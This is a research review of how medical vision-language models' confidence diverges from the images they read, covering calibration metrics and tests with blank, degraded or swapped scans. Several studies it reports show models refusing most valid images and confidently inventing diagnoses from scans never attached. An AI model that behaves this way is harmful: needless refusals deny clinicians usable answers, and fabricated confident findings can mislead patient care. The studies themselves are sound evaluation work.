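# When a medical vision-language model's stated confidence disagrees with the image

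## What does it mean for a model that reads medical images to be uncertain?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In radiology, researchers mostly test VLMs on two tasks. In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), the model answers a typed question about a scan, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" In report drafting, the model writes the description that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. In both tasks, the output carries some signal of how sure the model is, which may be a percentage, a word such as "likely", or the probabilities the software computed while generating the text. A doctor would like to use that signal to decide whether to double-check an answer, but it can disagree with the image. A model may answer firmly about an image that shows nothing useful, or hedge about a finding that any trained reader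 would spot.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, describe medical VQA models as overconfident whether or not their answers are right. They add that most methods for correcting stated confidence come from work on text-only models and ignore the image.

### From pixels to words

MedGemma 1.5 is a convenient example because Google publishes its design. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it shares the architecture of Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model, and adds a medical image encoder, a network with 400 million parameters that turns a picture into lists of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Gemma 3. The software resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 squares, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder produces a list of numbers for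 each square. Averaging the lists from neighbouring squares then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a last step converts each of the 256 remaining lists to the format that the language model uses for words.

These 256 lists are the visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) Each visual token covers a patch 56 pixels wide. A small effusion that only rounds off the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs may occupy a few of them.

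From here on the image is just more input to a text generator. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, describe the usual sequence: the visual tokens come first, then the tokens of the question, then whatever the model has written so far. The language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. For an image $v$, a question $u$ and an answer $r$ of several tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

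$$P(r \mid v,u)=\prod_t P(r_t \mid v,u,r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

Not every VLM has this design. Gemma 4 12B takes pixel patches directly, with no separate encoder, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), and *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o encodes images. But text generation, the part that matters for confidence, works in much the same way across these models.

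The formula has no term for "how clear was the film". The model's only output is a set of probabilities over the next token, and each of those probabilities blends what came through from the image with the wording of the question and with habits from training. If "Yes" gets 0.85, nothing in the 0.85 separates the share that the radiograph contributed. When a user asks for a percentage, the model writes "85%" by the same process, token by token. So any confidence that reaches the user has already passed through language. The balance can also shift within one output. Srivastava and colleagues tracked LLaVA-Rad, a radiology VLM, on 100 chest X-rays and found that its attention to the visual tokens declined as the report got longer, while attention to its own earlier text rose. (Attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences an output.)

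### Where confidence shows up

The most direct way to get a model's confidence level is to ask for it. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this across several kinds of VLM in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* and found that stated confidence often matched accuracy poorly, although the mismatch was smaller in models that reason with images. They prompted the models for their reasoning, then a final answer, then a confidence score, and included a sample output with the score filled in as 80%. The sample may have influenced the scores the models gave.

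Hedging words also express confidence, but without a number. "Effusion", "probable effusion" and "effusion cannot be excluded" express different degrees of belief, and a drafted report usually contains no other indication of the model's confidence.

The answer probability is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen answer. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the possible next tokens. A third measure is the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. These measures are finer-grained than words, but each probability depends on the text so far, as the formula above shows. A model that has just written "blunting of the left costophrenic angle suggests fluid" will tend to give "Yes" a high probability, whatever the film shows.

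The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They collected 15 answers per question with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 1.0. The same model then grouped answers that meant the same thing, and the spread over groups gave a score:

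$$\mathrm{DSE}=-\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Fifteen identical answers score 0 and fifteen different ones score about 1.18. Answers to a yes/no question form at most two groups, so they can't score above about 0.30. Wienholt and colleagues rejected questions that scored above 0.3 in their stricter setting, so nine answers of "effusion" and six of "no effusion" would score 0.29 and pass.

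Users of closed commercial models can see less of this than they could a couple of years ago. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities, and any temperature setting, whenever the model's reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in some of the smaller GPT-6 models, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for using Claude with OpenAI's software, says that requests for token probabilities are ignored and that the field for them in responses is always empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities as a new Gemini feature, but a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the Gemini 3 series intentionally no longer returns them.

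A hospital that buys access to such a model therefore gets the text, including any number it asks for, and can pay to ask again. Anthropic's interface returns one answer per request, so 15 answers take 15 requests. Wienholt and colleagues report that their procedure on GPT-4o costs about 72 US cents per question, mostly for comparing the answers with each other, and takes about six seconds when the calls run in parallel. Researchers can inspect everything in open models like MedGemma, which is one reason so much of the research uses them.

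### The film, the perception and the prose

People use "the model is uncertain" for at least three different situations.

The film itself may be ambiguous. If experienced radiologists would disagree about a faint haze at the lung base, a better model may not settle the question from the same film. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too few training examples and shrinks with more data, and with distributional uncertainty, which arises when a case differs from anything in training.

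A model may also perceive a clear image poorly. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that shrinking high-resolution images to the encoder's fixed size can make small objects disappear, and offers a workaround that feeds in the image as separate crops. A radiologist viewing the image at full resolution may see a finding that never reached the language model.

A model's wording can also sound sure or unsure regardless of what the model perceived. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models* addresses the risk of erroneous findings stated in assured language. *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) analyzed mistakes that a medical VLM made with low entropy, meaning with confidence. About 22% of these mistakes on one radiology question set (VQA-RAD) and 42% on another (SLAKE) came from confusing left and right in unambiguous images. Which side is which depends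 on whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's back or front.

In this report, **linguistic uncertainty** is the doubt in the model's text output, whether it appears as a stated number, hedging words, the answer probability or variation across repeated answers. **Visual uncertainty** is how far the image, as the model perceives it, leaves the answer open. **Divergence** is a mismatch between the two, in either direction.

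Visual uncertainty "as the model perceives it" is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that the result can depend heavily on the method. They used deliberately misleading everyday pictures that a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, had answered questions about wrongly. Their first measure converted each visual token inside the model into a probability distribution over words and averaged the entropies. Some pictures had low entropy, and the model's answers hardly varied when the question was repeated. In the paper's illustration, the object is a bag and the model answers "pouch" every time. The second measure was how much the answers varied when the pictures were altered slightly without changing their content. The answers then varied between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", so pictures that counted as visually certain by the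 first measure counted as uncertain by the second. The second seems closer to what a doctor would want to know, since an answer that changes after a trivial change to the image was never well supported by it.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses yet another definition. It scores visual certainty by combining how much the model's output probabilities change when random masking hides 80% of the image with the entropy of the words in the model's own description of the image. A model that ignores the image would get a low visual certainty score, though one could equally say that it has formed no judgment about the image at all. The entropy is also computed from generated text, so it is a kind of linguistic uncertainty even though it counts toward a visual score. Two papers that report "visual uncertainty" may therefore be measuring different things, and it's worth checking their definitions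 before comparing their numbers.

### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. For simplicity, we assume the model perceives the X-ray about as well as a radiologist does, so a clear image means low visual uncertainty.

On an upright chest X-ray with a large effusion, the fluid whitens the bottom of one side and has a curved upper edge. If the model answers "Yes, 95%", its confidence fits the image. The answer could still be wrong in some other respect, such as the side, but the doctor has an accurate idea of how much the image supports a "yes".

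On a portable film of a patient lying flat, fluid spreads out behind the lung and leaves only a faint haze, which could also be something else. "Possibly, 55%" fits this image just as well, and it gives the radiologist a reason to look again or order an ultrasound.

If the model answers "No effusion, 95%" about that same hazy film, the divergence is dangerous. A radiologist with a long worklist may move on, leaving the fluid untreated. A confident "Yes" could lead a doctor to put a needle into a chest that did not need one. Even if the answer happens to be right, the stated confidence removes the reader's reason to check a film where checking would help.

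The opposite mismatch occurs when a model describes a large, obvious effusion as "cannot be excluded, 55%". This leads to an unnecessary scan or a delay. It may do more harm over time, because readers who see hedges on obvious findings will learn to skip all hedges, including the ones that mean something. Radiologists hedge as well, and models learn to write from their reports. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) describes another way the mismatch could arise. It covers medical VLMs that receive a retrieved report along with the X-ray, in cases where the two conflict. To test whether the models detect the conflict and conceal it, Eldagla and colleagues manipulated the models' internal representation of conflict and, separately, forced a choice between two options. Neither made the models report a contradiction, and attention to the image dropped on the mismatched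 pairs. They conclude that the conflict registers as hedged uncertainty. A stray sentence in an old report could therefore be enough to make a model hedge about an effusion that the film shows plainly.

### How researchers score confidence

Divergence compares a model's stated confidence with the image. Standard measures compare that confidence with an answer key, because that is what most test sets provide.

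The basic idea is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Suppose a model answers ten effusion questions, states 90% each time, and gets six right. Its accuracy is 0.60 and its confidence 0.90, so the gap is 0.30. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test set. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

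$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the squared gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. In the example, six answers contribute 0.1² and four contribute 0.9², which averages to 0.33. A lower score is better, and it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

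AUROC measures only that second ability. When the task is detecting errors, as in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026), AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

These measures can point in opposite directions. Here are three imaginary models, each with the same six right answers out of ten:

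| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 80% on the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help with any particular patient because it is the same for all of them. The model in the bottom row has the worst ECE of the three, and a doctor who took its 80% at face value would be wrong every time. But a hospital could still use it well by accepting answers stated with more than 85% confidence and sending the rest to a radiologist.

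That policy, called selective prediction, accepts an answer when its confidence passes a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Researchers describe it by its coverage, the share of answers it accepts, and its risk, the error rate among the accepted answers.

Real models fall well short of that bottom row. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, for its confidence on thirteen general benchmarks, many of them mathematical. Its ECE averaged 0.42, and its average AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than guessing. Seifi and colleagues compared sources of confidence on twelve open VLMs, also with non-medical images. For detecting errors, a stated number reached an AUROC of 0.60 and the true-or-false self-check reached 0.71. The best method, which measures how far ten repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.74. With that method, the models could answer 46% of the questions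 while keeping the error rate among those answers to at most 20%. Given their average accuracy of 61%, a perfect ranking of answers by confidence would have let them answer roughly three quarters.

Wienholt and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 706 radiology questions, and it answered 51.7% correctly. After they rejected every question with a spread above 0.3, it was right on 76.3% of the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1 was right on 54.8% before the filtering, which left 499 questions. The abstract gives its accuracy on those as 63.8%, but the paper's figures for the two datasets work out to about 68%.

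GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both old models, and much of the gain came from dropping most of the questions in one hard category. In the larger dataset, the filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about scan type for GPT-4o, but only 11 of the 125 about the abnormality, which is the kind of question a doctor would want answered. GPT-4.1 was more consistent on the abnormality questions, so 31 of them passed the filter, but it got only three of those right.

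## Does a model become less confident when the image is removed or made useless?

Several groups have tested whether a model's confidence drops when they keep the question the same but use a counterfactual image, meaning that they remove the original image, blank it, degrade it or swap it for a different one. A black image contains no information about the patient, so any confidence in the answer must come from somewhere else. Confidence is harder to interpret on an ordinary X-ray because nobody can say exactly how much the model should have learned from the image.

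When the image is removed or made useless, a model's confidence should fall about as far as its accuracy does, which doesn't have to be all the way to zero. If most X-rays in a test set show no collapsed lung, "no" is a good guess without any image. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the question's wording and its training alone, and a model with a good prior could reasonably be 70% confident without the image.

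### Yes/no questions without the picture

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*. They gave seven small open models, three of them medical, yes/no questions from three collections of medical images (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). Each model answered each question with the real image, with no image, with an all-black image, and with a random different image from the same collection. Confidence here is an answer probability, the larger of the probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. The table shows averages over all the models and collections, and the gap calculated from those averages.

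| Input | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.109 | 0.487 |
| No image | 0.544 | 0.790 | 0.246 | 0.496 |
| Black image | 0.540 | 0.794 | 0.254 | 0.304 |
| Random other image | 0.560 | 0.901 | 0.341 | 0.294 |

The models became slightly less confident when the image was removed, but their accuracy fell much more. Accuracy dropped from 26 percentage points above a coin flip with the real image to 4 without it, which means the models were using the images. Their confidence, measured by their answer probabilities, dropped from 37 points above the coin-flip level to 29.

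Some of the 0.901 in the bottom row, which looks the worst, may be justified confidence about the wrong patient. For example, a model might be asked whether there is an effusion and given another patient's chest X-ray, which is clear. "No" correctly describes that X-ray, but the scoring compares it with the first patient's answer. The low share of "yes" answers fits this explanation, since a random image will usually lack the finding in question. The models still did not flag the mismatch between picture and question, although a question about effusion fits almost any chest film.

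Wu and colleagues also report that the models gave the same answer as with the real image 60.4% of the time when they had no image and 57.3% of the time when they had a black one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated series of yes/no answers with the same shares of "yes" as the models' answers would agree about half the time anyway. The confidence figures are stronger evidence, and Wu and colleagues use shifts of this kind to build a risk score for individual answers.

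### Asking for the number

A radiologist using one of these models would never see those probabilities. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) instead asked four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to state their confidence on two tasks. The models graded breast density from A to D and assigned a BI-RADS category, the 0-to-6 scale that determines whether a woman goes back to routine screening, has more imaging or needs a biopsy. The RSNA mammogram dataset supplied single images, and EMBED supplied 14,303 whole exams with up to 15 views each.

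Nam and colleagues used a single prompt to request the letter of the best answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every option, and a one-sentence explanation. The scores did not have to add up to 100, so a model without useful evidence could score every option low. They also added "None of the above" to each list so that a model did not have to pick a category. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank gray image, or left it out. In those three conditions, "None of the above" is the right answer.

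This set-up compares the model's confidence in the option it chose with its confidence in the correct option. If a model picks BI-RADS 1 on a blank image with a confidence of 95 and scores the correct option, "None of the above", at 5, the gap is 90 points. A negative gap would also be odd, because the model would have scored the correct option higher than the one it picked.

On the EMBED exams, MedGemma-4B's average confidence in its chosen answer rose when it should have fallen, from 57 with the real mammograms to 95 with blank or missing ones. Its score for the correct option fell to 10 or less. The model almost never chose "None of the above" on these exams, so it was confident in a specific BI-RADS category for a breast it had not been shown. One possible reason is that a real exam contains details that compete with the model's default answer and a blank one doesn't, though the experiment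 can't confirm this.

InternVL3-8B's confidence also rose on the useless inputs, from 18.5 to 57.6. But the model switched to "None of the above" on about three quarters of them, so part of the rise may be confidence in a correct refusal. Its scores were erratic even when it refused. In the RSNA tests without an image, it sometimes chose "None of the above" while giving that option a score of about zero.

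The refusal rates for BI-RADS questions on the RSNA set differ widely between models:

| Model | Chose "None of the above" on real mammograms | On useless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% |

Qwen2-VL looks the most careful in the right-hand column, but it also refused 62.8% of the real mammograms, all of which had a correct category on the list, and got only 2.9% of them right. Visual grounding means that an answer depends on the relevant content of the image, and a model that refuses most images will be right about the bad ones without it. Nam and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL as abstaining almost regardless of the image. That is slightly too harsh, given the 29-point rise in refusals, but the other tests support their suspicion. When they shuffled the options and added fillers such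 as "Not Assessable", Qwen2-VL changed 99% of its BI-RADS answers, mostly to a filler or "None of the above". On EMBED, it refused 68% of the unrelated photographs but none of the blank or missing exams.

InternVL3's jump from 13.7% to 91% is better evidence that a model can notice a missing mammogram. But the same model got only about 8% of the real BI-RADS questions right. Always giving the most common category would score 59.4%, and none of the four models did that well. MedGemma came closest with 42.4%. So the study removed mammograms that these models could barely read, and a model that reads them well might behave differently.

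### Tissue slides reduced to a map of nuclei

Larger commercial models do lower their stated confidence when the picture gets worse, at least on breast tissue. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, showed 58 microscope images of stained tissue to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models classified each image as malignant or benign and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In another condition they received only a mask, a black-and-white map of where some of the cell nuclei lie, without texture, glands or surrounding tissue. Each model judged every case five times per condition.

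With the masks, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%, which is worse than calling every case benign (55.2%). Mean confidence fell from 79.8 to 67.6, but a model that is guessing between two options should be near 50. Confidence also no longer helped tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the real images, correct answers averaged 5.6 points more confidence than incorrect ones, while on the masks they averaged 0.8 points less.

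The models behind these averages differed considerably, with mean confidence on the masks ranging from 55 to 81. The lower figure is roughly what a doctor would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.3% of the time on the real images and 50.3% on the masks, but the images have been public since 2008 and may have been in its training data.

Repeating the question was more informative than asking for a confidence score. The five answers to a case disagreed at least once 40.5% of the time with the real images and 76.4% of the time with the masks. Five coin flips would disagree about 94% of the time, so the answers on the masks were fairly close to random. Anyone who ran the model several times would have noticed this, but it can't be seen from a single answer with a stated confidence of 68. The prompt also gave the models no way to decline, and all 5,220 outputs in the study complied with it.

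### Diagnoses from scans that nobody attached

A model that can write freely can say that there is no image, but early in 2026 leading models often didn't. Researchers now call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received and doesn't acknowledge that the image is missing. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) reports that mirage rates in the first measurements were above 60% for leading models.

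Those measurements used 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5, serving as the judge, counted a reply as a mirage only if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so every counted mirage used unhedged language. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a complete normal report. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a nonexistent MRI. Given the same question about a tissue slide, one model identified it as kidney and another as heart muscle. Instructing models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate in nearly all of them.

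Models can also score well without images. In the most extreme example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. It then ranked first on the benchmark, ahead of the leading vision-language models and human radiologists. This is better evidence about ReXVQA than about the other models, because training on the benchmark's own questions meant Qwen2.5-3B could learn to infer the answers from their wording.

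*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) cites another result from the same line of work. For three quarters of the questions on three benchmarks, at least one of three leading models answered correctly without the image. This figure also needs discounting, because three independent guesses at a question with four or five options would include a correct one about half the time.

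GPT-5.1 did worse on all three of those benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. One interpretation is that the model uses subtle cues in the question when it answers as if an image exists, but not when it is told to guess. However, the guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the missing-image statement was not the only difference between the prompts. More relevant to confidence, GPT-5.1 behaved differently once it was told that the image was missing, but did not detect the absence on its own.

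Newer models do better, but not reliably. Vohra tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded by their makers, with a prompt that claimed one attachment when there was none and asked for a diagnosis on a structured form. When the prompt gave no patient details, Claude refused every request about chest X-rays, brain MRIs and skin moles. Gemini named a disease or a normal result in about 6% of the chest X-ray requests and less often in the other two groups, and GPT-5.4 made something up in 11% of the chest X-ray requests and 19% of the mole requests. Vohra warns against comparing these rates with earlier ones, because the form explicitly asked whether an image was present.

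When Vohra added one sentence about the patient, Gemini still refused nearly every time. GPT-5.4 now invented diagnoses at least some of the time for all 36 combinations of patient and scan. For a 32-year-old Black man with a chest X-ray, it diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 attempts. Claude still refused for 30 of the 36 combinations. But for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. It refused all 100 times when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, so a safety test that used that wording would have missed the melanoma diagnoses for this patient.

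In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still named the disease. A doctor reading the explanation would know to ignore the diagnosis, but hospital software that copies only the diagnosis field into a record would leave out that warning. Vohra analyzed the diagnoses but not the confidence scores that the form also collected, so the analysis shows when these models give a diagnosis, not their stated confidence in it. It is difficult to repeat Wu and colleagues' measurement on commercial models because their makers mostly withhold the token probabilities.

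### Images that are damaged but still there

Poor-quality scans are much more common than missing ones. Patients move, low-dose CT scans are noisy, and old equipment leaves artifacts. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 kinds of such damage and tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 24,894 questions. For each kind of damage, three radiologists set one level that left the diagnostic features intact and another that made diagnosis hard but still possible. The study measured confidence by how much a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed. As the damage got worse, accuracy fell, but the repeated answers continued to agree.

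A radiologist could still have read these images, so a confident answer about one of them isn't absurd in the way that a confident answer about a black rectangle is. But the model could not read them as well as before, and the consistency of its answers did not reflect its increased visual uncertainty.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added increasing noise or blur to individual images over 14 steps, ending with a completely black image. They used cases that MedGemma had initially answered correctly, with its probability concentrated on one answer, and offered "I don't know" as an option at every step. They mainly compared results at the step where the share of confident, correct answers had fallen to what a model could get by always giving the same answer. At that step, MedGemma still chose an answer over "I don't know" for every skin image and about 85% of the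 radiology questions. For photographs of the retina, it did so for 65% of the noisy images but only 16% of the blurred ones.

For most combinations of dataset and damage, the answer probabilities were more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones, which gave some warning of errors. But as the blur on the skin images increased beyond that step, 78.5% of the wrong answers still had a concentrated probability, so a hospital that relied on this signal would have missed many errors.

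The clearest contrast between answer probability and stated confidence comes from photographs of food. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small open models 100 pictures of dishes with four possible names for each, then damaged the pictures in six ways at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including 0.87 on the darkest pictures, where it was right only 22% of the time. Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probabilities detected errors much better than its stated confidence, with AUROCs mostly between 0.92 and 0.99, against about 0.5. SmolVLM rarely stated a number, and its answer probabilities detected errors less well.

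Some of those AUROCs are based on very few mistakes. The model was 99% accurate on the 100 undamaged pictures, so it made one mistake, and the AUROC of 0.92 means only that this wrong answer had a lower probability than 92% of the right ones. The conditions with more mistakes are more informative. Under severe glare, where the model made about 13 mistakes, the answer probability scored 0.91 and the stated confidence 0.69. In the darkest pictures, the only condition where the model was usually wrong, it made about 78 mistakes and the answer probability lost its advantage, scoring 0.62 against 0.68 for the stated confidence, with margins of error that overlap almost completely.

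In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) ran the same 2-billion-parameter model at the same level of darkness and found an accuracy of 0.60 instead of 0.22, perhaps because of a different prompt or more forgiving scoring of short replies. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B reached 0.80, and its answer probabilities did fall as the images got worse. Ferdous set a probability threshold at which this model would answer 90% of the undamaged images. At the same threshold, it answered only 39% of the darkest images, all correctly. Averaged over all conditions, its answer probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.98. Its stated confidence reached only 0.69, barely better than the 0.61 of a 2-billion-parameter version compressed in the same way.

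These pictures are easy for the models, which reach about 90% accuracy, and choosing among four dish names is much simpler than answering most medical questions. MedGemma's concentrated wrong answers on blurred skin images suggest that the AUROC in medical use won't be near 0.98. But medical models probably can also contain information about their own errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

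### Is a blank image a fair test?

One objection is that nobody taught the models what to do with a blank image. Ahmed and colleagues point out that training data pair each question with its image, so training rewards good answers to genuine pairs but doesn't constrain what the model does with an empty picture. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. Before any special training, the ten open models they tested, on medical and everyday images, produced mirages on 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images. After they trained the models on examples in which the right response was to decline, mirages on blank images disappeared. Evidently the models could learn to tell a blank picture from a real one, but ordinary training had not taught them to respond differently. If so, confidence on a blank image may reveal little about confidence on a murky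 but genuine film.

Blank images are also easy to detect without the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate that treats a missing image as an all-black one, checks whether the pixels vary, and triggers a refusal if they don't. Hospitals should add a check like this, since it is easy to add and uploads can fail or attachments get lost anywhere. But the check doesn't show whether to trust the model on the images that pass.

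A black image may introduce a cue of its own, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, the models answered "yes" to 49.6% of the questions when there was no image and to 30.4% when the image was black. Average confidence was nearly the same in the two conditions, 0.790 with no image and 0.794 with a black one, so their main finding doesn't depend on whether the image was missing or black.

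Refusal rates are much more fragile. Hao and Floresca found that MedGemma chose "I don't know" for all 256 black images paired with retina questions, none of the 346 paired with skin questions, and 15 of the 128 paired with radiology questions. When they moved "I don't know" from the end of the retina answer list to the beginning or middle, refusals fell from 100% to zero. A researcher's conclusion about whether MedGemma recognizes a useless image with these questions would therefore depend on the order of the answers.

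Letting a model decline to answer can change the result just as much. In Hao and Floresca's test, which offered an "I don't know" option, the small open model Ovis refused 98.6% of the radiology questions even though the images were undamaged. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used an overlapping set of questions without that option, and Ovis answered often enough with no image to supply hundreds of examples of mirages. Wu and colleagues' confidence scores have a related weakness. They compare only "yes" with "no", so a model that would have written "I can't see an image" if allowed to answer freely could still look confident. Nam and colleagues avoided this by offering "None of the above" and scoring each option separately, and MedGemma's confidence still went up.

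The test is also a poor guide to what a model does when the image is present. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that a model can reach the same answer without an image in two ways. It may rely on the wording of the question, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. They base this hypothesis on patterns in two models' internal activity and leave the causal tests to others. To find likely mirages among answers given with an image, they look for answers that closely match the content and wording of what the model writes without it. They concede that this is only a proxy, because a model that reads a clear chest film correctly and a model that guesses "no effusion" from habit can produce the same sentence.

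## Are confident answers the ones that rest on the finding in the image?

Most scans that reach a model are real, so a harder and more useful test keeps a valid image and changes only the part that should decide the answer. If a model still reports an effusion on a chest X-ray after the effusion has been removed from the image, something else must have produced the answer. A doctor would also want the model's confidence to be highest when the answer depends on the finding. So far the evidence suggests the opposite, although simple arithmetic may be part of the reason.

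### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Most of the questions ask whether a named finding is present, and the rest ask whether a sentence from a report fits the image. Five of the systems are VLMs. Two are language models that received only the question, which shows how well a system can do using the language prior alone. The eighth, the vision-only reference, receives only the image. It combines RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on X-rays, with a simple statistical classifier for each finding.

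Both swaps keep the question and replace the X-ray with another patient's. In the same-label swap, the correct answer is the same for both patients. If the first patient has an effusion, so does the second, and the model should still answer "yes". In the opposite-label swap, the second patient has no effusion, and the answer should change to "no". The main results for both swaps count only the questions that the model answered correctly before the swap.

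A perfect reader would change every answer under the opposite-label swap and none under the same-label swap. A reader who answered by flipping a coin would change about half of them under either swap. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

| System | Correct answers changed, opposite-label swap | Correct answers changed, same-label swap |
|---|---|---|
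| Vision-only reference | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its answers don't depend on the finding. The top four systems do use the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap made those answers wrong. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 more questions from CheXpert, a separate collection from Stanford.

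The averages combine findings with very different results. The four image-using systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and about consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces). On atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), three of the four changed only 2% to 6%, so their answers about that finding were nearly fixed.

Even a changed answer doesn't prove that the model responded to the finding, because the second patient differs from the first in other ways too. The second patient may lack a chest tube, for example, or may have been X-rayed standing up instead of lying in bed. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement films only on the label. On the questions where both replacements happened to have the same view as the original, the gap between the two rates shrank from 23–42 percentage points to 16–34.

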